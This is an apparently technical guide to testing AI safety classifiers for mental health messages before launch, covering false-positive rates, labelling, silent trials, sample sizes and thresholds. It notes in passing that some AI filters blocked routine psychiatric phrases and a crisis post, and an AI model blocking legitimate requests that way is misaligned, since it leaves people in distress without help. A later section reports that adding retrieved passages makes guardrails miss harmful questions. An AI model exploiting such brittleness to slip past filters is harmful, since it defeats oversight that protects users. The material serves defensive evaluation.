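| Guardrail | False-positive rate at 90% sensitivity | False flags among about 1,092 safe messages |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard (8B) | 3.1% | 34 |
| MindGuard (4B) | 4.1% | 45 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 6.6% | 72 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 8.4% | 92 |
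| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 71.3% | 779 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 82.2% | 898 |

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard came last in Farinhas and colleagues' test, although it had the highest English score in Abdullahi and colleagues' test of guardrails with African policies. The scoring method may explain part of the difference. Farinhas and colleagues ranked messages by the probability each model assigned to the word "unsafe". A model that reasons before it answers may put nearly all its probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold. Even so, a good result with one written policy did not guarantee a good result with another.

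MindGuard shows that a detector can move from machine-written to human-written text without failing. Its training data came from conversations between two language models, one playing the patient and the other the therapist, while psychologists wrote the test messages. Both sets of conversations were therapy chats and used the same definition of risk. Zhang and Ren's detector had neither advantage when it moved from Reddit to the AI logs.

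The comparison favours MindGuard, because Sword Health developed the detector, the definitions and the test. Psychologists who play patients may also express risk more clearly than real patients do. The test has only about 42 unsafe messages, so one more miss would lower sensitivity by more than two percentage points.

False positives matter in therapy because they may cause a chatbot to withdraw from the conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that people may then feel dismissed or abandoned and stop seeking help.

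### Counselling transcripts

Filters could make an AI therapist useless by blocking subjects that therapy has to cover. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*. They ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 on 258 transcripts of human counselling, 154 showing good counselling and 104 showing poor counselling. They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, to recognise harmful replies by therapists.

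Kim and colleagues report sensitivity and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The false-positive rate follows from the two figures:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = 1 + \text{sensitivity} - 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy}$$

| Model | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
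| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.09 | 0.53 | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 33% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.51 | 0.58 | 35% |

OpenAI's endpoint and ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing, so on this evidence they would rarely interrupt therapy, unlike the Azure filter that blocked routine psychiatric phrases. Llama Guard flagged about a third of the harmful cases and a third of the acceptable ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. The fine-tuned model was a little better. The sensitivities are consistent with a total of 35 harmful cases, of which it caught 18. If the other 223 transcripts were acceptable, it also falsely flagged about 78 of them, and its precision would be 19%, compared with 14% for picking transcripts at random.

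Llama Guard flagged 28% of the transcripts, and about 90% of its flags fell under "specialized advice", a category for financial, medical or legal advice. Flagging such advice may make sense for a general chatbot, but counsellors give advice as part of their job, so this is policy shift. Without that category, Llama Guard would have flagged about 3% of the transcripts, close to the 2% for OpenAI's endpoint and 1% for ShieldGemma, and would probably have lost most of its apparent advantage in sensitivity.

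The labels limit what these results can show. Kim and colleagues say they labelled each transcript by OpenAI's categories, which include self-harm, violence and harassment, but they present the results as a test of whether models detect toxic replies by therapists. A client who describes self-harm fits OpenAI's categories even if the therapist responds perfectly, and a therapist who brushes off a client's grief may do harm without fitting any of them. The paper reproduces a flagged conversation in which an angry client mentions pushing her sister out of the way. Whether that flag is correct depends on whether the labels are meant to mark content in OpenAI's categories or toxic replies by therapists.

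Two of the researchers independently labelled the first 25 transcripts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They then divided the remaining transcripts between them, so each of those had only one labeller. For these reasons, a sensitivity of 0.09 does not mean that OpenAI's endpoint would miss 91% of suicidal clients. The study does suggest that these filters cannot monitor the quality of an AI therapist.

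### A flag or a level of severity

A crisis detector with only a yes-or-no output gives staff little guidance on what to do next. Krishnan and colleagues match each of their four levels to a response. Someone who mentions suicide only in passing may just need information about where to find help. Someone who wishes to be dead needs a conversation and a safety plan. If the person has a method in mind or access to one, a clinician should assess them promptly and help limit that access. An attempt, or immediate plans for one, is an emergency. How suicidal ideation is measured also matters legally, because California's companion chatbot law requires evidence-based methods.

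Krishnan and colleagues used the 516 forum posts to test whether existing tools can tell these levels apart. OpenAI's endpoint returns scores, not levels, so they chose cut-offs from the distribution of scores. The endpoint's best F1 was 0.860 when they merged the levels into low and high severity, but its average F1 across all four levels was only 0.395. It put 69 of the 123 posts about methods or active planning in the top level, along with actual attempts. It did the same with 21 of the 54 posts by people who felt hopeless or wished to be dead but had no plan. A service that relied on those levels would send emergency help to many people who needed a different response.

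Even the score of 0.860 is less impressive than it looks, because 335 of the 516 posts were high severity, and labeling every post high severity would score 0.787.

Krishnan and colleagues also gave language models a prompt in which a psychiatrist, Jungjin Kim, defined each level. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.562 across the four levels. It chose the right level for 59% of posts and was within one level for 89%. On the simpler split between low and high severity, it scored 0.836, slightly below the endpoint. On this evidence, a service would benefit from the language model only if it responded differently to different levels.

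Claude Fable 5 is a more powerful model than Haiku but came no closer to the psychiatrist's grades, scoring 0.520. When the researchers first showed Haiku 32 graded posts, the share of other posts it graded correctly rose from about 60% to 65%.

The study does not establish how much the definitions contributed. The researchers did not run the same language models on a prompt without the definitions, so the gap between 0.395 and 0.562 could come from the definitions, the models or both. One model's score varied by only about 0.02 across three wordings of the clinical prompt. Kim also wrote the definitions and the prompt, and graded all 516 posts. He finished the prompt before he began grading, but the models were still following instructions from the person whose judgements they had to match. Two other psychiatrists regraded 20 of the posts and never differed from each other or from Kim by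 more than one level, but only Kim graded the other 496.

Every post in the test came from a suicide forum, so none were about unrelated topics such as homework or football. The test therefore cannot show how often a tool would flag people who were not talking about suicide.

A second test partly fills this gap. It used 405 single sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which expressed ordinary emotions and did not refer to suicide. The endpoint's F1 for distinguishing low from high severity fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. One reason is that only a third of these sentences were high severity, compared with two-thirds of the Reddit posts. But labelling every sentence high severity would have scored 0.50, which is the lowest possible score for a tool that catches every high-severity sentence. The endpoint must therefore have missed some high-severity sentences as well as rating mild ones too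 high.

Whether a language model should reason before grading also depended on the type of text. When Haiku wrote out its reasoning first, its F1 on the Reddit posts fell from 0.562 to 0.435, but its accuracy on the clinician's sentences rose from 72.1% to 76.5%. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the model interpret an ambiguous sentence but leads it away from the definitions when it grades a long story. Length may not be the cause, because the sentences were also tidier and had a different mix of severity levels. A deployer who chose settings by testing on tidy sentences could make the detector worse on patients' own messages.

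### Mental health records

In clinical notes, a professional usually describes what a patient did or said. Kormilitzin and colleagues tested two models on 268 of 1,352 notes from Oxford Health, an English mental health service. The first was Gemma 3, a general language model with 27 billion parameters that ran inside the service's secure system. The researchers refined its instructions using labelled notes but did not retrain it. The second was RoBERTa, an older type of model, which they trained on the remaining 1,084 notes. The table gives the F1 scores.

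| Task | Gemma 3 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm present | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Recent (within 90 days) | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Historical | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Timing unknown | 0.39 | 0 |

Both models were much better at detecting self-harm than at determining when it occurred. The scores for historical and unknown timing are imprecise because the notes contained few such cases. The experts also agreed less about timing (kappa 0.71) than about whether self-harm had occurred (kappa 0.86).

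Gemma's errors show that the way a clinical note is written can mislead a detector. It sometimes mistook template wording in a risk assessment for a report of self-harm, and it missed brief mentions of self-harm in long accounts of a patient's life. It also treated phrases such as "a few weeks ago" as too vague to count as recent, and clinicians' current concern about a patient could lead it to label an old event as recent.

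Which model performed better depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether a note described recent self-harm, RoBERTa scored 0.81 and Gemma scored 0.74. A hospital that needs to know only this and has labelled notes might do better with RoBERTa, the older model.

Kormilitzin and colleagues expect similar results at other mental health services in Britain, which keep similar records. They expect general hospitals and family doctors to need a substantially different model, partly because general hospitals rely more on codes and less on written accounts. They did not test either prediction. They had used a smaller Gemma model to select notes that probably mentioned self-harm, so precision would be lower in ordinary records, where such notes are rarer.

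Studies of hospital notes sometimes have different detection targets. *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models* tested how well Llama 2, now several generations old, detected suicidality in 100 German psychiatric admission notes. The best version had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 92%. Suicidality normally covers thoughts as well as acts, but in Oxford, a note that a patient "wishes to end it all" counts as no self-harm unless it also mentions an act. A detector moved from the German task to the Oxford one could therefore produce false positives on notes that mention only suicidal thoughts, even if it identified suicidality correctly in every note.

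### Specialist models and shared labels

Choosing a model trained for mental health may not avoid these problems. Kalinich and colleagues (2026) tested 127 freely downloadable language models on three tasks reviewed by psychiatrists, including detecting suicidal thoughts. According to Krishnan and colleagues' summary of the results, newer models, larger models and those with general training in following instructions did better, but extra mental health, medical or safety training gave no reliable gain over the original models.

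MindGuard's success does not necessarily contradict this. Its developers trained and tested it on the same risk definitions, so it learned one particular policy. General training in mental health may teach a model a lot about depression without teaching it whether a certain service wants an alert about an old suicide attempt. The test texts in Kalinich and colleagues' study were also artificial, so the study provides little evidence of how far any of the models would degrade on patients' own writing.

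To compare detectors fairly across settings, researchers need labels that mean the same thing in each one. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) combined 12 public mental health datasets into a collection of about 239,600 texts. Only 0.5% of the texts had labels, and the researchers discarded these labels because they were inconsistent and often wrong. Four experts then labelled 206 texts for six kinds of crisis, with only moderate agreement (kappa 0.55). GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with one another, and the researchers used it to label the 2,046 texts in the main test. A detector's score on that test therefore measures how closely it agrees with GPT-4o mini, on a task where experts often disagree.

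The combined data also lost some context, because Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues kept only the user's side of each conversation and joined the messages together. If a counsellor asks whether someone is thinking of suicide and the person answers "yes", the data include only the "yes".

Byun and colleagues had experts label their test posts directly, but the way they corrected the labels may have favoured some models. They sent 131 of the 600 posts back to a psychologist because the labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This process did not cover posts where the experts and models might have made the same mistake, so any corrections could raise those models' scores but were unlikely to lower them. Gemini's score also leaves out 14 of the 600 posts because its own content filter blocked them, although people who wrote such posts to a crisis service would still need an answer.

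## Testing a classifier on local data before launch

A clinic needs to validate a classifier locally, by testing it on labelled cases from that clinic, because published error rates cannot show how it will perform on the clinic's own messages. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of such local evidence a major gap in medical AI in *Artificial intelligence in context*.

The deployer first writes down what the classifier is for, agrees on a labelling policy with clinicians, and sets the results the classifier must achieve before launch. The classifier then runs on live messages without affecting care, and clinicians label a sample of those messages. Much of the statistical guidance concerns clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of some outcome. The same arithmetic applies to safety classifiers because it uses only counts of right and wrong decisions.

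### What a flag should mean

A hospital might describe a classifier for its patient portal as follows. Adult patients and the parents of child patients write the messages, in English or Spanish. The classifier's input is each new message and the three before it. A flag moves the message to the top of the duty nurse's queue. Labellers can see from this description that they need to judge whether a nurse should read each message within the hour. If a flag instead blocked an AI's answer, they would judge whether the answer could hurt the patient, and many of the labels would change.

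The description also determines which texts belong in the test. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* that a test result means little unless researchers have defined the population of texts it applies to. In their example, a model finds one type of relationship between proteins in research abstracts. Its precision was 62.5% on the official test set, but when experts checked 30 of its high-confidence predictions on newly drawn abstracts, only six were right. The 62.5% comes from only 24 predictions, but the gap is still too large to explain by chance. A model's high confidence scores on new text therefore can't replace checking its predictions against labels.

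Some local text may be unfit for testing. Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems for Population Health*, recommend starting with simple counts. In a registry of 50 million American rheumatology notes, they found dates from 1800 to 8018, and the most common note length was two words.

Before testing, the hospital should decide whether to count errors by mention, by document or by patient. Suppose someone in crisis sends five urgent messages in an evening and the classifier flags only the fourth. It has missed four of the five messages but has identified the patient, perhaps too late. If a flag leads to a phone call, the hospital should count errors by patient and record how long after the first urgent message the flag came.

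### Agreeing on the labels

Clinicians should help to write the labelling policy and then apply it independently to the same batch of messages. The choice of agreement measure matters because harmful messages are rare, so labellers can agree on most messages by chance. The three psychologists who labelled the therapy chats for Farinhas and colleagues agreed unanimously on 94.4% of messages, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, was only 0.57.

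The two figures are compatible because most messages were plainly safe, so even careless labellers would usually agree. The psychologists disagreed about roughly 64 of the 1,134 messages, while a majority of them judged only about 42 unsafe. Because the disputed messages outnumbered the unsafe ones, a classifier's measured sensitivity could depend heavily on how the disputes were settled.

Labellers can find the source of a disagreement more easily if they record facts as well as a verdict. The mental health guardrail in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) extracts sixteen facts from a conversation and applies rules written by clinicians, so anyone who disputes a decision can trace it to a particular fact or rule. Human labellers could similarly note whether a message mentions a method, concerns the past or is about someone else. If two labellers agree on the facts but not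 on the verdict, the policy is unclear. The paper reports that the guardrail is not yet clinically validated, because that would require clinicians' labels for the extracted facts.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, provide a good model for labelling. They tested tools for finding urgent messages among texts from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled each of 2,000 messages without seeing the tools' predictions or one another's labels. The majority label was used, and a senior physician decided cases without a majority. Agreement on whether a message contained a hazard was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.82).

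Labellers should also see only the information the classifier will have when it runs. Farinhas and colleagues hid the AI therapist's reply to each message until the psychologists had submitted their rating, since a reply that expressed alarm could have influenced the rating.

### Running on live messages without acting on them

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the classifier processes live messages but care staff do not see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which radiologists did not see the AI's findings. The team used the results to choose settings and prepare safety documents.

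A silent trial can expose faults that a test on exported data would miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images, rather than text, to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

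The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and had more obstructed kidneys on the right side, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. A text classifier could fail in a similar way if the live system cut off long messages or removed emojis.

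After correcting the fault, Kwong and colleagues retrained the model and tested it on a third set of images, where its AUC was 0.91. They needed new images because they had already used the second set to find the fault and retrain the model.

A silent trial does not produce the labels needed to check a classifier's output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Far fewer of them reported checking the AI's output against the clinical facts than reported standard performance scores. The review also found no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a more recent review, also concludes that the method is not yet standardised.

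Crisis messages also raise an ethical problem, because reviewers will sometimes find a message from someone in danger whom staff have overlooked. Reviewers need to read messages soon after they arrive and have a rule for passing on emergencies immediately, even though doing so means the trial is no longer fully silent. If the classifier did not flag the message, it should still count as a missed case.

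The hospital may also need approval to run a silent study. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, these studies typically qualify for expedited ethics review in the United States, but the review board must decide whether the software is a medical device.

### Which messages to label

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 messages in a silent trial, and about one in 200 is harmful. A random sample of 2,400 messages would contain only about 12 harmful ones. Reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless messages and still have a poor estimate of sensitivity.

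A better plan is to sample flagged messages at a higher rate than unflagged ones and then correct for the difference. In this example, reviewers read 400 flagged and 2,000 unflagged messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Reviewed | 400 | 2,000 |
| Harmful among those reviewed | 80 | 2 |
| Messages that each reviewed one represents | 5 | 49 |
| Estimated harmful messages in total | 400 | 98 |

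The weight in the fourth row is the number of messages in the group divided by the number reviewed. Multiplying the harmful messages found by their weights gives an estimate for the whole month:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{80 \times 5}{80 \times 5 + 2 \times 49} = \frac{400}{498} \approx 80\%$$

Without the weights, the calculation would be 80 out of 82, or 98%, and a classifier that misses one harmful message in five would look almost perfect.

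The 80% estimate is very uncertain because it depends on just two missed messages. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 harmful messages per 2,000 unflagged ones, or 12 to 354 missed messages in total, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 53% to 97%. This range does not include the smaller uncertainty about the flagged messages.

One labelling error would also make a large difference. If a second clinician decided that one of the two missed messages was harmless, estimated sensitivity would rise from 80% to 89%. Every unflagged message labelled harmful therefore deserves a second reading.

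Labeling more messages would narrow the range. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged messages and found ten harmful ones, the estimate would stay at 80% but the range would shrink to about 69–89%. At 20 seconds a message, reading the extra 8,000 would take about 44 hours.

Sampling by score can make better use of reviewers' time. Suppose that 3,000 of the unflagged messages scored just below the threshold and included 84 of the 98 missed cases. Reviewers could read 600 of those 3,000 messages, each representing five, and 1,400 of the other 95,000, each representing about 68. With the same 2,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases would fall from about 69 to about 36.

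This gain depends on most missed cases having scores near the threshold, which the deployer cannot know beforehand. A classifier that handles a dialect poorly may give a suicidal message in that dialect a very low score. In Basu and colleagues' study, physicians found hazards in ten of the 244 messages that at most one of 13 tools flagged, a rate of 4.1%, or half the rate in the whole test. Reviewers therefore need to read many low-scoring messages too.

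Labelling only the flagged messages, which staff have to read anyway, gives a fair estimate of precision (20% in the example) but no information about what the classifier missed. It also makes comparisons between two classifiers unfair. If every labelled case is one that classifier A flagged, A will have a sensitivity of 100% on those cases, and classifier B can only equal it or do worse.

### How many harmful cases are enough

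When harmful cases come from a simple random sample, the margin of error for sensitivity depends on the number of harmful cases and not on the total number of messages. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for this and other measures. For an expected sensitivity $s$ and $n$ harmful cases, the 95% margin is:

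$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 100 harmful cases and a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points. The table shows the margin for other numbers of harmful cases, and how many messages a simple random sample would need to include that many if one in 200 were harmful.

| Harmful cases | Margin at 90% sensitivity | Random messages needed |
|---|---|---|
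| 30 | ±11 points | 6,000 |
| 100 | ±6 points | 20,000 |
| 139 | ±5 points | 27,800 |
| 400 | ±3 points | 80,000 |

Whittle and colleagues generally suggest an interval no wider than ten points in total, which here requires 139 harmful cases. An older rule of thumb is at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept it as a starting point but recommend calculating the required sample size for the particular model and setting.

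Tests of calibration usually need more data. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies of a COVID-19 model whose predictions were correct on average, with 100 patients in each study. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. A small test could therefore badly mislead a hospital that wants to read a guardrail's scores as probabilities.

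The simple formula can also give too small a margin. In the example of 100,000 messages, it would give about nine points for the 82 harmful messages reviewers found, but the real uncertainty is much larger because the two missed messages carry so much weight. Messages from the same person are also less informative than messages from different people. The roughly 42 unsafe messages in Farinhas and colleagues' test came from only about 17 conversations, so an error in interpreting one patient could cause a classifier to miss several at once. A deployer can allow for this by treating each conversation as one unit when calculating the margin.

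A classifier that catches every harmful case in a local test may still miss some after launch. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ harmful cases is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $m$ gives an upper limit of approximately $3/n$. The miss rate could still be as high as 3% after a test with no misses in 100 harmful cases, or 26% after one with no misses in ten.

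The same rule also gives an estimate of how many harmful messages the classifier could have missed. If reviewers had found nothing harmful among the 2,000 unflagged messages, up to about 147 of the 98,000 could still have been harmful. Since the classifier caught 400 harmful messages, its sensitivity could then have been as low as 73%.

The simple formula gives a margin of error of zero when sensitivity is 100%, so software may report no uncertainty. Whittle and colleagues warn that the formula is unreliable near 0% and 100% or when the sample is small. They suggest the Agresti–Coull interval as an alternative, which adds two successes and two failures to the data before calculating the margin.

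### Results for each group of users

An average can hide a failure in a small group, as Azure's overall block rate did. Suppose a classifier catches 85 of 90 harmful messages in English and 5 of 10 in Spanish. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but it misses half of the patients in danger who write in Spanish.

A deployer should decide which groups to examine before the test, because checking dozens of groups after seeing the results would almost certainly turn up some that looked bad by chance. Site, note type, language and user role are sensible choices, since errors in earlier studies often varied with a hospital's templates, the kind of document or the patient's dialect. The correct label can also depend on the user's role, as with questions about toxic doses.

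Small groups need extra sampling. Basu and colleagues had 165 hazards and put a warning on results for any group with fewer than 30. Only 3.7% of the patients were Hispanic, so if hazards were spread evenly, about six would have come from them, too few to show whether the tools worked for Hispanic patients. A hospital with the same problem could review every flagged message from a small group and a larger share of its unflagged ones, then use weights to combine the groups.

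Results from a small group can be falsely reassuring. In Kwong and colleagues' final silent trial, the model had a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a reported interval of 100% to 100%. But only six of the girls' kidneys were obstructed, so by the exact version of the zero-miss rule, the model could still miss up to 39% of such cases.

False-positive rates are easier to compare than false-negative rates because harmless messages are plentiful. A few hundred from each clinic may be enough to show that a filter blocks harmless questions far more often at one clinic than at another.

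If a small service cannot collect enough harmful cases, it could pool data with similar services that use the same labelling policy. But the pooled result will not reveal a fault that affects only one service. Until it has better evidence, the service could use the classifier only to decide the order in which staff read messages, while ensuring that staff still read every message promptly.

### Deciding against limits set in advance

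Writing down the acceptable limits before testing makes it harder for a team to excuse a disappointing result after months of work. Clinicians should help choose these limits. In Kwong and colleagues' study, clinicians set a target of 90% sensitivity because missing an obstruction would be particularly harmful.

Basu and colleagues required a tool to have a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 80% to sort messages without a physician's help. If clinicians would review every flagged message, the tool needed only a sensitivity of at least 80%. They chose thresholds for the main comparison on separate messages and fixed them before the test. None of the 13 tools met the requirements for sorting messages without a physician, and neither did any of 217 ways of combining them by vote or 156 two-stage sequences.

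Several tools met the second limit, but a tool can do so while performing only slightly better than chance. Basu and colleagues highlight a simple statistical model that caught 85.5% of hazards. Clinicians would have had to read the 72.9% of messages it flagged, and the same number picked at random would have included about 72.9% of hazards. Of the flagged messages, 9.7% contained a hazard (the model's precision), compared with 8.2% of all messages.

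They also chose that model's threshold using results on the 2,000 test messages, so the 85.5% is probably a little too high. A hospital would need fresh messages to confirm the figure.

A classifier can meet a minimum sensitivity by flagging nearly everything. Kwong and colleagues' faulty model reached 100% sensitivity this way. The limits should therefore also cap the number of flags per day at what staff can handle and, if a flag blocks someone's question, cap the false-positive rate.

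A hospital should compare its minimum acceptable sensitivity with the lower end of the interval. In the example of 100,000 messages, the estimate just reaches 80%, but the true figure could be 53%. A hospital that requires at least 75% should not launch on this evidence. It could label more messages or restrict what the classifier does. If it changes the threshold or the model, it should run the final test again on new messages.

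During the silent trial, the hospital should also record which harmful messages its staff find without the classifier. A classifier with 60% sensitivity may be more useful than one with 80% if the first catches messages that arrive at night and would otherwise wait until morning, while the second catches only messages that nurses already notice within minutes.

### When invented cases help

Invented cases are useful for testing dangers too rare to appear in a short trial, such as a child who has swallowed a battery. Staff can also test the whole system by sending a made-up message that describes a suicide plan and checking whether it reaches the right person. Pairs of messages that differ in one detail, such as "I took the tablets" and "I didn't take the tablets", can show whether the classifier handles that detail correctly.

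Cases written by physicians are a poor way to estimate a classifier's sensitivity on real messages. Basu and colleagues also tested their tools on 41 such cases, 27 of which contained a hazard. They ran three language models with and without similar labelled messages from the service in the prompt as examples. The table gives the sensitivities.

| Model | Written cases | Written cases, examples added | Real messages | Real messages, examples added |
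|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 100% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 100% | 32.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 74.1% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

A team that tested only on the written cases would have concluded that Claude and GPT were nearly ready and that adding examples made them perfect. On real messages, both models missed about two-thirds of hazards, and adding examples made them worse. The written cases included few hazards, but the drop in performance is far too large to be due to chance.

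The reason for the drop is less clear. Basu and colleagues point to patients' informal language, and 59.1% of the real messages contained colloquialisms, compared with 19.5% of the cases physicians wrote. They also mention abbreviations and unstated context, but by their counts both were less common in the real messages. Perhaps the physicians wrote typical emergencies, which are easier to recognise. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would need to test them on real messages to find out.

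### Changing the surroundings of a message

A classifier may mislabel a message surrounded by other text even if it labels the same message correctly when it appears alone. Many health assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. If the classifier receives the combined text, a harmless leaflet could change how it classifies the question.

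In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding retrieved passages changes a guardrail's verdict, using three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models from OpenAI. They gave each guardrail 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five relevant passages from Wikipedia. To test output filtering, they kept the AI's answer the same and changed only whether the guardrail's input included the passages. They counted each changed verdict as a flip.

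| | Input filtering | Output filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of verdicts that flipped | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guardrails | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |

With the passages, the share of harmful questions that the input filters missed rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points, even though the passages made none of the questions safer. Llama Guard 4 was the worst affected. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and about nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong.

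She and colleagues found the same leniency with 1,569 harmless questions. Adding documents changed about 14% of the input filters' verdicts, but only a third of these changes were for the worse, because the filters often allowed questions they had wrongly blocked before. A test that used only harmless questions could therefore make the added documents look like an improvement.

One passage was enough to cause many flips, and adding more made only a modest difference. Random passages also caused flips. A guardrail's stability as an input filter did not predict its stability as an output filter. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable input filter but the least stable output filter. A deployer that plans to use a guardrail for both should test each use separately.

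Simple remedies did not solve the problem. More reasoning reduced the larger gpt-oss model's flip rate by about 0.5 points for input filtering and 1.5 points for output filtering. Instructions to ignore the retrieved passages reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

The test used general guardrails, general questions and Wikipedia passages, so the rates may differ for medical documents. The direction of the effect may also differ, since longer patient records made Azure's filter block more harmless requests in Fleming and colleagues' study. A hospital therefore has to run the test with its own leaflets, templates and records.

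An organization deploying a classifier could run a few hundred local messages through it twice, unchanged, to measure how often the verdict varies by itself. It could then add a standard letterhead, an unrelated leaflet or a routine section of a record to each message, and count how many more verdicts change. This count requires no labels, so clinicians need to label only the messages whose verdicts changed.

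The added text must not change the correct verdict. For example, a record of kidney disease should change the verdict on a dose of ibuprofen, so a flip in that case may mean the classifier is working. A low flip rate also doesn't prove the classifier is accurate, since a classifier that allows every message will never flip.

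## Resetting thresholds, recalibrating and retraining

When a classifier does poorly in a local test, the deployer has to decide how much of it to change. Moving a threshold takes minutes, while retraining can take months of labelling and needs a fresh round of tests. But the easiest remedy helps only if it suits the kind of shift. For example, moving a threshold can't make a classifier recognise an abbreviation it has never seen. The table lists the remedies roughly from least to most effort.

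| Remedy | What it can fix | What the deployer needs | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | A poor balance between misses and false flags | Labelled local messages | No threshold gives an acceptable balance |
| Prevalence correction | Prevalence shift | The new prevalence | Harmful messages score lower than they used to |
| Score recalibration | Scores that are too high, too low or too extreme | Often 100 or more labelled harmful cases | The corrected scores barely differ from one another |
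| Rewritten policy | Policy shift, if the guardrail reads a policy | Clinicians' time and a test set | Deleting a rule leaves the verdicts unchanged |
| Corrective layer | Policy shift and some input shift | Hundreds of labels and access to the model's internals | False blocks rise |
| Local fine-tuning | Input shift or policy shift | Hundreds to thousands of labels | The gain disappears on fresh messages |
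| Replacement | A classifier that ranks local messages badly | A complete new local test | The new classifier does no better on the same messages |

The evidence on these remedies comes mainly from clinical risk scores, medical summaries and guardrails on general content, and almost none of it comes from guardrails on health messages.

### Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose clinicians decide that missing a suicidal message is 20 times as bad as a false flag. If a message has probability $p$ of being suicidal, the expected cost of leaving it alone is $20p$ and the expected cost of flagging it is $1-p$. Flagging is the better choice when

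$$20p > 1-p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{21} \approx 0.048$$

For other costs, the threshold is the cost of a false flag divided by the sum of the two costs. The threshold of 0.048 follows from the clinicians' judgement of those costs. Among messages that score exactly 1/21, staff will read 20 harmless ones for each suicidal one. Precision across all flagged messages will be higher, because many of them score well above the threshold.

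*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that this rule relies on calibrated scores. If only one in 200 messages scored at 0.048 is suicidal, a clinic that flags them is acting as if a miss were 199 times as bad as a false flag. Its staff will have to read far more messages than the clinicians intended.

A deployer with uncalibrated scores can instead try each possible threshold on labelled local messages and choose the one with the lowest total when each miss counts as 20 and each false flag as one. If reviewers labelled a larger share of flagged messages than of unflagged ones, the deployer has to apply the weights from the silent trial to these counts. The final test again needs fresh messages. The chosen threshold may also flag more messages than staff can read, in which case the clinic has to find more staff or accept more misses.

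A threshold chosen for one classifier can work badly with another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models for software that decides when to offer a user a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold across the models, and one model lost 28 F1 points when it used another's threshold.

A threshold can stop working as intended on new texts even if the classifier stays the same. *UniGuard* (2026) tests guardrails that decide a case themselves when they are confident and otherwise pass it to a person or a stronger model. The researchers set the threshold so that the guardrail would decide at least 80% of cases. Without training to calibrate its confidence, the guardrail decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three unfamiliar benchmarks, so reviewers would have received about three times as many cases as planned.

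Some guardrails offer almost no choice of threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guardrail that reasoned before giving its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When limited to 1% false positives, it kept about a tenth of its sensitivity. A deployer can check for this without labels by plotting the scores of a few hundred local messages.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

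If only the share of harmful messages has changed, a deployer can correct the scores with arithmetic. The correction works on odds, where a probability of $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$:

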